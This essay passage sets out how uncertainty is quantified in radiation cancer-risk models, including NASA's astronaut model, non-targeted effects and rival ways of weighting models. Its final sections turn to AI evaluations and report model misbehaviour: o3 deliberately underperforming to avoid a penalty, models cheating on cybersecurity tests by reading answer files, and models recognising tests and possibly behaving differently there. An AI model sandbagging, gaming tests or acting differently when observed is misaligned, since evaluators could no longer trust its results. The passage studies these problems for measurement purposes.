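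The upper end of the thyroid range for the whole population is ten times the lower end, compared with 56 times for the girl. One reason is that Land and colleagues assumed that dose errors on different atolls and in different years are unrelated, so an overestimate in one place partly cancels an underestimate in another. If a mistake in the fallout calculations affected every atoll in the same way, it would not cancel out, and the range for the population would be too narrow.

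### From committee reports to calculators

Formal uncertainty analysis of this kind became established in radiation protection in the late 1990s. In 1997 NCRP, the US advisory council, published an analysis that gave a range of 1.5 to 8.2 percent per gray for the risk of fatal cancer from whole-body exposure to low-LET radiation.

EPA followed with a similar analysis that also covered individual organs. Puskin, Nelson and Pawel (1999), in *Estimating Radiogenic Cancer Risks*, treated the total error as a product of independent errors, each with its own distribution, and combined them by Monte Carlo sampling. The sources were:

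- the limited number of cancers among the survivors
- wrong causes of death on death certificates
- changes in risk as survivors age
- transfer from Japan to the United States
- errors in the survivors' doses
- extrapolation to low doses and dose rates
- for alpha particles, their effectiveness relative to gamma rays

Some of these distributions shift the estimate as well as widening its range. An autopsy study had shown that death certificates lead researchers to underestimate the radiation risk, so Puskin and colleagues multiplied the estimate by a factor averaging 1.15, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The number of cancers was a minor source of error for solid cancers as a group, at about 14 percent, but a much larger one for single organs such as the oesophagus, at about 50 percent.

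EPA's standard estimate at the time was 5.75 percent per gray. The 90 percent interval ran from about a third of that value to about twice it, or roughly 1.9 to 11.5 percent. For lung cancer, the lower end was a fifth of the standard estimate. EPA's 2011 estimate is almost the same, at 5.8 percent, but its interval is narrower, at 2.8 to 10 percent.

Puskin and colleagues acknowledged that two of their sources of uncertainty were not fully independent. People exposed as children contribute much of the predicted lifetime risk, but in the 1990s most of them were only just reaching the ages at which cancer is common. Data on them were therefore sparse, and how their risk would change in later life was unknown. Separating the two errors would have required an extensive reanalysis of the survivor data. The team also called its confidence intervals "subjective" wherever a distribution rested on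 judgement.

Computer programs now make the same kind of calculation for individual people. The compensation program mentioned earlier, the Interactive RadioEpidemiological Program (IREP), estimates the probability that radiation caused a person's cancer, which is

probability of causation = ERR ÷ (1 + ERR)

An ERR of 1 corresponds to a 50 percent probability that radiation caused the cancer. If the Marshallese girl developed thyroid cancer as an adult, the mean ERR of 0.17 would imply a probability of about 15 percent, but there is also about a 2 percent chance that her true ERR is above 1. The designers of a compensation scheme have to decide how much of this range to take into account, and a generous scheme could pay claims that would be rejected on the central estimate. Land and colleagues used IREP's DDREF distribution and its allowance for the delay before cancer appears.

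The Radiation Risk Assessment Tool (RadRAT), an online calculator from the National Cancer Institute, estimates future risk instead. A user enters a person's sex, year of birth and organ doses, and the program returns the lifetime risk of developing cancer with a 90 percent uncertainty range. It is meant for doses below 1 Gy. *About the Radiation Risk Assessment Tool (RadRAT)* lists eleven cancers with models from BEIR VII and eight with models that the institute developed later.

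RadRAT accounts for uncertainty in the risk models, the delay before cancer appears, the DDREF and the transfer between populations, according to *Projected lifetime cancer risks from occupational radiation exposure*, which applies the program to medical workers in South Korea. For chronic exposure, RadRAT uses a lognormal DDREF with a median of 1.5. It draws samples by the Latin hypercube method, as *Determine Cumulative Radiation Dose and Lifetime Cancer Risk in Marfan Syndrome Patients* describes. *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (2025) uses one simulation to follow X-rays through model bodies and estimate the doses to 18 organs, and a second, RadRAT, to convert those doses into cancer risk.

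Two careful calculations for the same people can disagree. *Assessment of Differentiated Thyroid Carcinomas in French Polynesia After Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* estimates that French tests will cause 29 thyroid cancers, with a 95 percent interval of 8 to 97. When the researchers repeated the calculation with RadRAT, Japanese life tables and cancer rates from 2010, they got 15 cases (3 to 34). The intervals overlap widely, but the central estimates differ by about a factor of two. Neither interval fully reflects how much the estimate depends on the choice of method and background data.

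### NASA's calculation

NASA's model for solid cancers adds error terms to the formula given earlier:

added rate of new cancers = S × B × [w × ERR × N × baseline rate + (1 − w) × EAR] × P × dose equivalent ÷ DDREF

On each run the program draws new values for the error terms, the quality factor inside the dose equivalent, the DDREF and the choice of model, w. It then converts new cases into deaths and adds up the risk over all organs and later ages. Slaba and colleagues list the distributions:

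| Input | Distribution in the 2025 model |
|---|---|
| S: sampling error in the survivor data | Normal, mean 1; standard deviation 0.2 for breast, stomach and several others, 0.6 for lung, 1 for oesophagus |
| B: error in the survivors' doses | Lognormal, centred near 0.9, GSD 1.3 |
| N: adjustment for never having smoked | Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 0.15 |
| w: relative or absolute model | 1 or 0, drawn at random according to the transfer weight |
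| P: cosmic-ray physics and shielding | Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 0.2 |
| DDREF | Student's t-distribution on a transformed scale, limited to values from 0.2 to 6 |
| Quality factor | Four parameters, three of them correlated |

The normal distribution used for cancer of the oesophagus, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, is not ideal. It gives negative values 16 percent of the time, which would mean that radiation prevents the cancer. This has little effect on the total risk, because that cancer contributes at most about 5 percent of it, and less than 1 percent for women who have never smoked.

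Correlations between the quality factor's parameters narrow its range. One parameter sets the overall height of the curve, and another, k, sets where the peak lies. Increasing the first raises the quality factor and increasing the second mostly lowers it, but in the fits to experiments they tend to be high together, so their errors partly cancel. A rough calculation from the published distributions gives the quality factor a GSD of about 1.7 at 90 keV/µm, compared with about 2.3 if the program drew the parameters independently.

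Slaba and colleagues give results for 35-year-olds who spend one year in deep space behind about seven centimetres of aluminium, when the Sun is quiet and cosmic rays are most intense:

| Astronaut | Mean REID | Upper 95 percent bound |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, never smoked | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Woman, average US smoking history | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Man, never smoked | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Man, average US smoking history | 1.4% | 3.4% |

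For the woman who has never smoked, the upper bound is 2.6 times the mean. Running the calculation once with every input fixed at its preferred value also gives 1.7 percent, so the sampling hardly changes the central estimate and mainly adds the range.

Her risk varies greatly between organs, in both size and certainty:

| Cancer | Mean risk of death | Upper 95 percent bound | Bound ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
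| Lung | 0.53% | 1.86% | 3.5 |
| Breast | 0.21% | 0.54% | 2.5 |
| Colon | 0.16% | 0.42% | 2.7 |
| Stomach | 0.14% | 0.78% | 5.5 |
| Leukaemia | 0.08% | 0.20% | 2.4 |

Lung cancer makes up almost a third of the total. Stomach cancer has the widest relative range of these five, although its sampling error is among the smallest. The choice between risk models probably explains this. Thirty percent of the stomach cancer runs use the absolute model, and they produce far higher risks than the rest because Japan has higher stomach cancer rates. All the breast cancer runs use the absolute model, so the breast cancer range includes no such jump.

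The mean risks for all organs add up to the total of 1.7 percent. The upper bounds for the organs add up to 5.6 percent, which is more than the total's upper bound of 4.4 percent, because runs that give a high risk for one organ often give a moderate risk for another. This cancellation is limited because the same errors in the quality factor, the DDREF and the physics affect many organs at once.

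### The largest source of uncertainty

NASA ranks its sources of uncertainty by varying one component at a time and dividing the upper bound of the resulting REID by its mean. The quality factor ranks first. In the input distributions, its upper bound at 90 keV/µm is 2.3 times its mean, compared with about 1.4 times for the physics. If the total risk were lognormal, removing all error in the physics would lower the woman's upper bound of 4.4 percent by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Better measurements of cosmic rays would therefore barely narrow the cancer estimate, though they are useful for other purposes, such as designing shielding.

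The range has narrowed since NASA's previous version. For a mission long enough to give the same woman a mean REID of 3 percent, the two models compare as follows:

| | 2020 model | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dose | 541 mSv | 661 mSv |
| Mean REID | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Upper 95 percent bound of REID | 8.7% | 7.5% |
| Mean risk of developing cancer | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| Upper 95 percent bound of developing cancer | 17.9% | 17.3% |

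The upper bound of REID fell from 2.9 to 2.5 times the mean, which Slaba and colleagues attribute mainly to the new quality factor. Smaller assumed errors in the physics also contributed. The old model gave light particles an error of 33 percent and a slight upward bias, and heavier ones an error of 25 percent. The new model uses 20 percent for both, a reduction they based on comparisons with instruments in space. Newer US cancer statistics slightly reduced the uncertainty from the survivor models. The DDREF contributes as much uncertainty as before because its distribution has not changed since 2012.

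The mission that reaches 3 percent is also more than a fifth longer than before, because the corresponding effective dose is 22 percent higher and the new quality factor gives a lower effective dose for each day in space.

Choosing a different distribution could shift the estimate by more than the revision narrowed it. Replacing NASA's DDREF distribution with the one Kocher and colleagues derived from human data would raise the woman's mean REID for the one-year mission from 1.7 to about 2.3 percent, with the quality factor unchanged.

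## Uncertainties that the calculated range leaves out

NASA's range for the 643-day mission, with a mean risk of 3 percent and an upper bound of 7.5 percent, is valid only if the model behind it is right. The range mostly reflects parameter uncertainty, or doubt about the numbers that go into the model. It leaves out most of the model-form uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model's equations describe the right processes.

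### Effects on cells that radiation misses

NASA bases its quality factor on the assumption that an ion harms only the cells it crosses. Many experiments suggest that an ion can also affect other cells. In a bystander effect, a cell that an ion has crossed sends signals that cause damage or cancer-related changes in its neighbours. Genomic instability can also appear in the descendants of irradiated cells. Both are known as non-targeted effects. Researchers have found them by aiming narrow beams at chosen cells, by moving fluid from irradiated cultures to unirradiated ones, and by blocking the signals with drugs.

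These effects matter most at low doses. The direct effect of ions shrinks in proportion to the dose, but one crossed cell can affect many neighbours, so the non-targeted part shrinks much less. Cucinotta and Cacao (2017), in *Non-Targeted Effects Models Predict Significantly Higher Mars Mission Cancer Risk*, describe the result as

RBE with non-targeted effects = RBE without them × (1 + C ÷ D)

where D is the ion dose and C is the dose at which the two kinds of effect contribute equally. They fitted this model to the Harderian gland tumours in mice that NASA also uses. For one beam of iron ions, C was about 0.05 Gy and the RBE without non-targeted effects was 8. The formula then gives an RBE of 12 at 0.1 Gy and 50 at 0.01 Gy. The increase cannot continue all the way to zero dose, because at least one ion has to hit a cell before its neighbours can respond.

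In space, a cell is unlikely to be crossed by more than one heavy ion in a year. The added risk therefore depends on how many neighbours each crossed cell affects. The mouse experiments did not use low enough doses to show this, so Cucinotta and Cacao tried three values taken from cell cultures:

| Area affected, as a multiple of the cell nucleus | Average RBE of cosmic rays | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|
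| No non-targeted effects | 5.0 | none |
| 4 | 7.1 | 1.4-fold |
| 10 | 8.0 | 1.6-fold |
| 20 | 10.5 | 2.1-fold |

The often-quoted doubling of Mars-mission risk comes from the largest of the three areas. It has some support from a later paper, *Non-Targeted Effects and Space Radiation Risks for Astronauts* (Cucinotta, 2023). Cucinotta used alpha-particle experiments to estimate the area at about 14 times that of the nucleus in hamster cells and 6 times in mouse cells. He predicted a 2.3-fold increase in cancer risk for missions to the space station and the Moon.

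Both predictions depend heavily on one type of tumour, in a gland that humans lack. According to the National Academies, RBE values for this gland are higher than for other cancer-related effects. Most other tumour experiments with heavy ions included at most one dose low enough to reveal a non-targeted effect. Shuryak, Sachs and Brenner (2021), in *Quantitative modeling of carcinogenesis induced by single beams or mixtures*, have since fitted a model with both targeted and non-targeted effects to tumours in a different strain of mice, using six types of ion. But Cucinotta points out that most studies still use doses above about 0.1 Gy, at which the average nucleus is hit more than once and non-targeted effects are hard to see. The lack of evidence from those studies is therefore little reason to think the effects don't occur in space.

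NASA leaves non-targeted effects out for two reasons. Slaba and colleagues want more low-dose measurements and a better understanding of the mechanism before they add these effects to a model that sets exposure limits. The quality factor also requires an RBE that levels off at low doses, as explained earlier. It is reasonable to be cautious about changing a regulatory model, but the mathematical requirement has no bearing on whether the effects are real.

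If non-targeted effects doubled the risk, the mean risk for the 643-day mission would be about 6 percent and the upper bound about 15 percent. The new mean would fall inside the published range, but only because other errors make that range wide. Slaba and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty analysis does not cover these effects.

The estimate also leaves out deaths from diseases other than cancer. Cucinotta calculates that, excluding non-targeted effects, adding heart and circulatory disease would raise the risk of death from space station and lunar missions by about 25 percent for women and 37 percent for men. *How Safe Is Safe Enough* also lists the possibilities that tumours from heavy ions are deadlier and that they appear earlier.

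### Inputs that have not changed since 2012

NASA rebuilt the quality factor for 2025 but kept several other parts of the cancer model as they were in 2012:

| Input | Origin | Uncertainty in the 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivor risk models | Analyses published from 2006 to 2008 | Assigned by judgement, guided by those analyses |
| Population transfer weights | Mostly BEIR VII (2006) | Random choice of the relative or absolute model |
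| DDREF | Central value from BEIR VII | Judgement based on several statistical analyses |
| Delay before cancer appears | BEIR VII | None |

Reviewers criticized some of these inputs before NASA adopted them. The National Research Council's *Technical Evaluation of the NASA Model for Cancer Risk to Astronauts* (2012) reviewed a draft that used a median DDREF of 1.75. NASA had justified this value partly because it was close to the average of various bodies' recommendations. The reviewers objected that those recommendations were not independent, so a simple average had little meaning. They asked for a value and a distribution that took better account of recent human and animal studies. NASA changed the central value to 1.5 but has not revised it since, although newer comparisons with nuclear workers point to a lower figure. The reviewers also asked NASA to justify the transfer weights that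 differed from those in BEIR VII.

Another modeller can start from the same structure and make different choices. Cucinotta led the work on NASA's 2012 model and now maintains his own version at the University of Nevada. It uses newer survivor analyses, with follow-up to 2009 for most cancers. It applies only the relative-risk model, because some of those analyses did not report an absolute-risk model, and its average DDREF is 2. Cucinotta also leaves out Harderian gland tumours when he sets the overall size of the quality factor, whereas NASA includes them. These choices are all defensible, and NASA's range already allows for some of them, because its program uses the relative-risk model in many runs and samples DDREF values on both sides of 2. But the program never uses the newer survivor analyses or a quality factor built without the Harderian gland data.

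Between 2020 and 2025, the upper bound of that range fell from 2.9 to 2.5 times the mean because of better information about radiation quality and physics. The narrower range does not mean that researchers now agree more about the DDREF, for which the evidence has become more contested. If a calculation keeps an old distribution after the evidence has changed, the total range can shrink while disagreement grows.

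A range can narrow without new measurements. In the draft that the National Research Council reviewed, the quality factor introduced a 3.4-fold uncertainty into the risk. NASA found that it could reduce this to 2.8-fold by fixing the relationship between two parameters so that the quality factor always peaked at the same type of track. The reviewers thought the idea was potentially valuable but found little explanation of why the peak should be fixed. Cucinotta uses such a constraint in the current version, arguing that it matches experiments. The narrower range is an improvement only if the constraint does match them.

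### Averaging rival models

A model ensemble is a set of rival models whose results analysts combine. Weather forecasters have long used ensembles. NASA began using them for astronauts' cancer risk in *Improving astronaut cancer risk assessment from space radiation* (Simonsen and Slaba, 2021), which covers parameter and model-form uncertainty. The 2025 quality factor comes from such an ensemble, in which each model's weight depends on its Akaike information criterion (AIC), the score for fit and simplicity described earlier.

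The two models that Cucinotta and Cacao fitted to the Harderian gland data show how the weights work. The model with non-targeted effects had the better AIC, by 4.65 points, so an ensemble of the two would give it 91 percent of the weight and the model without them 9 percent. The average RBE of cosmic rays would then be between 6.9 and 10.0, depending on the assumed area, instead of 5.0. Under the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, the gap is only 0.56 points and the weights are 57 and 43 percent. If an analyst removes the model with non-targeted effects, the other gets 100 percent under either score, although its fit to the data has not improved.

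NASA did something similar on a larger scale when it reduced its full ensemble of 378 models to those without non-targeted effects. Slaba and colleagues report how much weight the models with these effects had received before that step:

| Data | Weight on models with non-targeted effects |
|---|---|
| Harderian gland tumours in mice | 94 percent |
| Chromosome damage in human lymphocytes | 66 percent |
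| Chromosome damage in human fibroblasts | Almost 100 percent |

These figures partly reflect how many versions of each idea the modellers included, so they support non-targeted effects less strongly than they appear to. The modellers used five ways to describe a non-targeted effect and one way to leave it out. If every model had fitted equally well, those with the effect would have received five sixths of the weight, or 83 percent. The mouse result is only moderately above that. The lymphocyte result is below it, so on average the lymphocyte models without the effect did better. The fibroblast result is the clearest, but it comes from the dataset that NASA excluded.

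Other measures of fit are also mixed. For the mouse tumours, the full ensemble has a chi-squared statistic of 40.5, compared with 57.5 for the reduced one (lower is better). For both kinds of chromosome damage, the reduced ensemble does better on this measure but worse on the sum of squared errors. Slaba and colleagues conclude that including non-targeted effects improves accuracy for some data but that models without them remain plausible. This is a reason to keep both kinds of model in the calculation, if that is mathematically possible.

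Even a full ensemble has a more basic limit. The weights always add up to 100 percent, so the calculation treats the true model as one of those on the list. All 378 models have the same general form:

effect = (effect on cells that are hit + effect on cells that are missed) × cell survival

The calculated range gives no weight to a process that its models leave out, however important. Agreement among the models is also weak evidence if they share a mistake. In 1962, when the Life Span Study had found an excess of leukaemia but not of solid cancer, an analyst could have averaged dozens of leukaemia models without predicting any solid tumours. An average of several models of AI misuse would have the same weakness if none of them included the way the harm later came about.

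Analysts can reserve some weight for the possibility that none of their models is correct. But an unspecified model makes no predictions, so no data can determine its weight, and analysts have to choose it by judgement.

### Whether to put probabilities on such unknowns

Statisticians and decision theorists disagree about whether such judgements should take the form of probabilities. The choice affects the mission estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that non-targeted effects either double the risk of the 643-day mission or do nothing, and let p be the probability that they double it. The mean risk is then

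3 percent × (1 + p)

A Bayesian would choose a value for p from the available evidence and revise it as new results arrive. If p is 0.5, the mean is 4.5 percent. Bayesians argue that a decision-maker cannot avoid choosing a value, because leaving the effect out of the calculation has the same result as setting p to zero, which is a much stronger claim than the evidence supports. Stating a probability also lets others criticize it and lets analysts calculate which experiment would be most useful. Bayesians also appeal to consistency, since people whose betting odds break the rules of probability can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

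Critics reply that a single number doesn't show how little anyone knows. A probability of 0.5 could describe a well-tested coin or a mechanism that researchers barely understand, and the calculation treats the two alike. The number may also depend on how the possibilities are divided. With the same biology, p is one half if "effect" and "no effect" get equal probability, but five sixths if the six options in NASA's ensemble do.

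One alternative is to use imprecise probabilities, which replace the single value with a range. If the evidence only shows that p is between 0.1 and 0.9, the mean risk is between 3.3 and 5.7 percent. Another is to present scenarios without probabilities, with a risk of 3 percent if the effect does not occur and 6 percent if it does. Cucinotta and Cacao do this, giving a separate prediction for each assumed area.

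Bayesians object that the ends of a range are as arbitrary as a single value, since nobody can say why p should stop at 0.9 and not 0.95. A range may also fail to settle the decision. If the limit were 4 percent, the mission's risk would be below it at one end of the range and above it at the other, so NASA would need another rule. It could always assume the worst case, but then the decision would depend on the most extreme scenario anyone had proposed.

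Defenders of imprecise probabilities accept that their method sometimes gives no answer, which they see as an accurate account of the evidence. They would leave the remaining choice to the people responsible for the mission instead of to a modeller who picks p. They can also answer the argument about bets, because someone with a range of probabilities can decline any bet that looks bad at one end of it. But declining such bets can mean missing a certain profit. Suppose one bet pays 15 dollars if the effect is real and loses 10 if it is not, and a second bet does the reverse. Someone whose range runs from 0.1 to 0.9 could refuse each bet separately, even though taking both would earn 5 dollars whether or not the effect is real.

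A single distribution suits some of NASA's inputs better than others. Several human studies bear directly on the DDREF, so a distribution can at least reflect how far they disagree. The 2012 reviewers accepted a distribution for the DDREF and objected only to its basis. For non-targeted effects, separate scenarios seem preferable, because so much depends on one type of tumour and on an area that nobody has measured in a living animal. In this example, however, 3 percent is too low under all three methods unless p is exactly zero.

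### From the upper bound to the mean

NASA has to set an exposure limit whether or not this dispute is settled. Its earlier standard, which the National Academies quote, kept the upper bound of each astronaut's risk at or below 3 percent. NASA's current rule, in its *Radiation Protection Technical Brief*, limits career dose to less than 600 mSv for all ages and both sexes, based on a mean risk of 3 percent.

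Both rules use the number 3, but they apply it to different points on the distribution. Behind the Black's *Study proposes new radiation standards in space* quotes the National Academies' estimate that the change would raise the permitted exposure about threefold for a 35-year-old woman and 1.5-fold for a 55-year-old man. For the woman, that increase is roughly the ratio of the upper bound to the mean in NASA's models of the time.

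Under the old rule, uncertainty directly shortened missions. *Space Radiation and Cancer Risk in Astronauts*, a 2026 review, describes an early analysis in which the uncertainty about Mars missions was 400 to 600 percent. The review adds that trips of more than 90 days beyond Earth's magnetic field would have failed the standards for low Earth orbit once that uncertainty was counted. Better knowledge could therefore make longer missions acceptable even if the average risk stayed the same, as the National Research Council noted in 2012. The table shows this for the 643-day mission, assuming that risk is proportional to time in space and that the mean stays at 3 percent:

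| Upper bound for 643 days | Longest mission with the upper bound at 3 percent | Longest mission with the mean at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 322 days | 643 days |
| 7.5 percent | 257 days | 643 days |
| 9 percent | 214 days | 643 days |

Under the new rule, the width of the range matters only if it also shifts the mean. This can happen with skewed distributions, but the effect is much weaker.

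The old rule also gave some protection against errors not included in the model. A 257-day mission has a mean risk of 1.2 percent. If non-targeted effects doubled this, the mean would be 2.4 percent, still below 3. The same doubling would take a mission planned to a mean of 3 percent up to 6 percent. But the old margin was not designed for this purpose, and its size depended on how uncertain the modelled inputs were. A deliberate safety factor would give the same protection more openly.

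The limit also depends on the model, because a dose in millisieverts already includes the quality factor. If NASA added non-targeted effects to the quality factor and it doubled, astronauts would reach 600 mSv in about half the time, with no change to the written limit. The 2025 revision has the opposite effect because its new quality factor gives a lower dose for each day in space. A mean risk of 3 percent now corresponds to 661 mSv, but Slaba and colleagues recommend keeping the limit at 600 mSv because NASA's standard calls for a review only when the relationship between dose and risk changes by more than 30 percent.

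Fairness was one reason for the change, because the old rule gave women less time in space than men. The trade publication SpaceNews reported that the new rule would create more opportunities for women. The choice of 3 percent is a separate value judgement, which NASA explains by comparing it with the cancer risks from smoking, lack of exercise and poor diet. According to the workplace safety magazine Safety+Health, the National Academies also recommended an independent analysis of how much risk is acceptable. Slaba and colleagues expect Mars missions and long stays on the Moon to exceed even the new limit, which will make that question more pressing.

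Because the range no longer determines the limit, its main use is to inform astronauts and the people who approve missions. The National Academies advised NASA to improve and expand how it explains radiation risks to astronauts, decision-makers and the public. Slaba and colleagues took this to mean that NASA must be able to trace its estimates and their uncertainties back to the underlying experiments. They also cited the National Academies in support of more individualized estimates. NASA still calculates each astronaut's risk by age and sex, but the 2025 program can adjust it for personal factors. One example is a common age-related mutation in blood-forming cells that raises the risk of cancer and heart disease.

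The calculated range excludes non-targeted effects, and some published models predict about twice the risk when these effects are included. NASA would have to explain this to astronauts separately, because tracing the range to experiments does not show what it omits. Someone who hears "3 percent, and probably no more than 7.5" could reasonably think that the second figure allows for everything that might be wrong.

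## Evidence from controlled tests of AI systems

Radiation researchers learn about heavy ions by exposing mice or cells to a measured beam. The closest counterpart for AI is a test under conditions that the evaluators control. Most of the evidence comes from three designs:

| Design | What evaluators measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | Share of set questions that a model answers correctly | Whether the answers help anyone achieve anything |
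| Agent task | Share of set tasks that a model completes, and the steps it takes | Whether real tasks resemble the set ones |
| Randomised trial | Difference that access to AI makes to people's results | Whether other people, tasks and models would show the same difference |

In an agent task, the model can use tools such as a web browser and works through many steps towards a goal. A randomised trial assigns people at random to work with or without AI. Benchmarks resemble cell experiments in some ways, because they are easy to repeat on many models but measure something far removed from harm.

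In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a chain of inferences from a score to a decision. Evaluators infer capability from the score, then real-world usefulness and safety from the capability. Errors at each step can make the final judgement too high or too low.

### Why scores can be too low

Testers often get less out of a model than a determined user could. Better supporting software made a large difference in the earlier example of GPT-4 Turbo, and more computing power has a similar effect. Evaluators usually limit computing power by setting a maximum number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the Anthropic model was still improving at a budget of 100 million tokens.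 Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that each tenfold increase in the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to cyber performance. If a model succeeds 20 percent of the time with 1 million tokens and gains 15 points per tenfold increase, it will succeed 50 percent of the time with 100 million, so a test that stopped at 1 million would measure less than half of that success rate.

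To predict performance with a billion tokens, evaluators would have to extend the line beyond their data, as radiation researchers do when they estimate risk at low doses. The line must bend eventually, because no success rate can exceed 100 percent, but the tests do not show where. AISI has found that raising the token limit changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

Faults in the test can also lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues report that errors in using tools accounted for more than half of failed tasks in some evaluations, and that scoring faults understated the results of two Claude models by 16 and 17 percent. They also examined a test set at a simulated airline service desk, which counted a task as passed only if the model succeeded on all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused this measure to understate performance by nearly 50 percent.

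A model may also underperform deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because a good result would bring a penalty. A larger token budget would not correct a score lowered in this way.

### Why scores can be too high

Passing a test sets a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model did the task as the testers intended. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test software's files. The strictest instructions against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four models cheated more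 when told not to.

Estimates of cheating vary widely. Kouremetis notes that a review by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in only 0.3 percent of the logs from one cybersecurity benchmark. NIST warns that its detection tool may have missed cases. Kouremetis's study and the NIST review also used different samples, so some of the gap between their figures may be real. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) reports cheating in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports some cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

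Even when a model passes a test without cheating, the result can mislead, because test tasks are usually cleaner than real work. In SWE-bench, models fix software bugs and automated tests check the results. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the software's maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity abilities on simulated networks that had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

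Evaluators can narrow this gap by making the test harder. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 tests there. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before a technical fault stopped the last one, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results show that the two Astra models can find weaknesses that nobody planted for them. But the 12 successes all come from one network, so they give little indication of how success would vary between companies. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do.

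The same problem occurs outside cybersecurity. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which AI systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. One hospital program for detecting sepsis had performed well in internal validation, yet it missed 67 percent of cases and raised alarms for 18 percent of patients. Mondal and Bhardwaj identify three causes: the test measures a convenient substitute for the real goal, it measures performance only briefly, or its average hides poor results for some groups. Because the cases are all documented failures, they cannot show how often good scores mislead.

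Errors in opposite directions may cancel on average, but they still add uncertainty. If limited effort and overly clean tasks each introduce an independent error with a geometric standard deviation (GSD) of 1.5, the combined GSD is about 1.8 by the formula given earlier.

### Trials of people with and without AI

A randomised trial can directly measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people could do without it. A benchmark cannot show this. Trial participants are randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so the two groups should otherwise be similar, and a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites interviews with 16 specialists who have run such trials in fields including biosecurity, cybersecurity and education.

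Trials of dangerous abilities need many participants because few novices succeed at difficult tasks. Suppose 5 percent of novices complete a laboratory procedure without AI and 10 percent with AI. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this doubling, researchers need about 430 people in each group at the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The guidelines recommend a threshold of 0.5 percent for new causal claims, which raises the number to about 730. A small trial that finds no significant difference may have missed a doubling. Researchers can get more information from fewer people by measuring progress on each step of the procedure, but partial progress may not predict who would finish.

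Participants who ignore the rules can also hide an effect. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10 to 30 percent, but a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it. That group's success rate rises to 15 percent, and the measured uplift shrinks from 20 percentage points to 15. The guidelines recommend monitoring compliance and keeping the same version of the model throughout.

Even a well-run trial covers only particular people, tasks and models. Applying its result to another group raises the same question as applying cancer risk estimates from Japan to the United States, which is whether the effect multiplies the baseline rate or adds to it. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 10 to 20 percent, and trained biologists succeed 40 percent of the time without it. With AI, the biologists will reach 80 percent if it doubles success rates, but only 50 percent if it adds 10 percentage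 points. Unlike radiation researchers, AI researchers can run a second trial with trained biologists. However, they cannot recruit people who intend to build a weapon, and they have to substitute harmless tasks for dangerous ones.

Published figures for uplift may not be comparable, because organizations use the word differently. According to the guidelines, RAND counts any improvement in human performance, AISI concentrates on harmful uses, and OpenAI has used the word for differences between versions of a model.

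Companies sometimes have to decide before such evidence is available. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This resembles NASA's old rule, because the companies acted on a harm they could not exclude instead of waiting for a best estimate.

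### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. A model may behave differently when it detects a test, which makes the result a weaker guide to its behavior in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. This adds to what they call the evaluation gap.

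*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on how often AI models recognize that they are being tested. Anthropic examined its models' internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26 percent of SWE-bench problems, 16 percent of a destructive coding test and less than 1 percent of real conversations. In a separate evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 9 percent of transcripts. Checking only what models write may therefore miss many cases, though the internal signals are indirect evidence.

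It is difficult to hide every clue about where an AI agent is running. AISI put an agent in an isolated environment and tried to conceal its location, but the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

evaluation differential = rate of a behaviour in tests − rate in conditions like deployment

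The transfer factor proposed earlier uses similar rates but divides the deployment rate by the test rate, whereas the differential subtracts the deployment rate from the test rate. In one example, a model schemes in 5 percent of test runs, and the safety limit is 10 percent. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the deployment rate is 25 percent, so the model passes the test but exceeds the limit in deployment. The corresponding transfer factor is 5. The −20 is an assumption used to illustrate the arithmetic, not a measurement.

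More runs of the same test cannot reveal the differential between test-like and deployment-like conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One always shows a certain behaviour in test-like conditions and never in deployment-like ones, while the other shows it half the time in both. Both models score 50 percent when averaged over an equal mixture of conditions, so evaluators have to report results for each condition separately to tell them apart.

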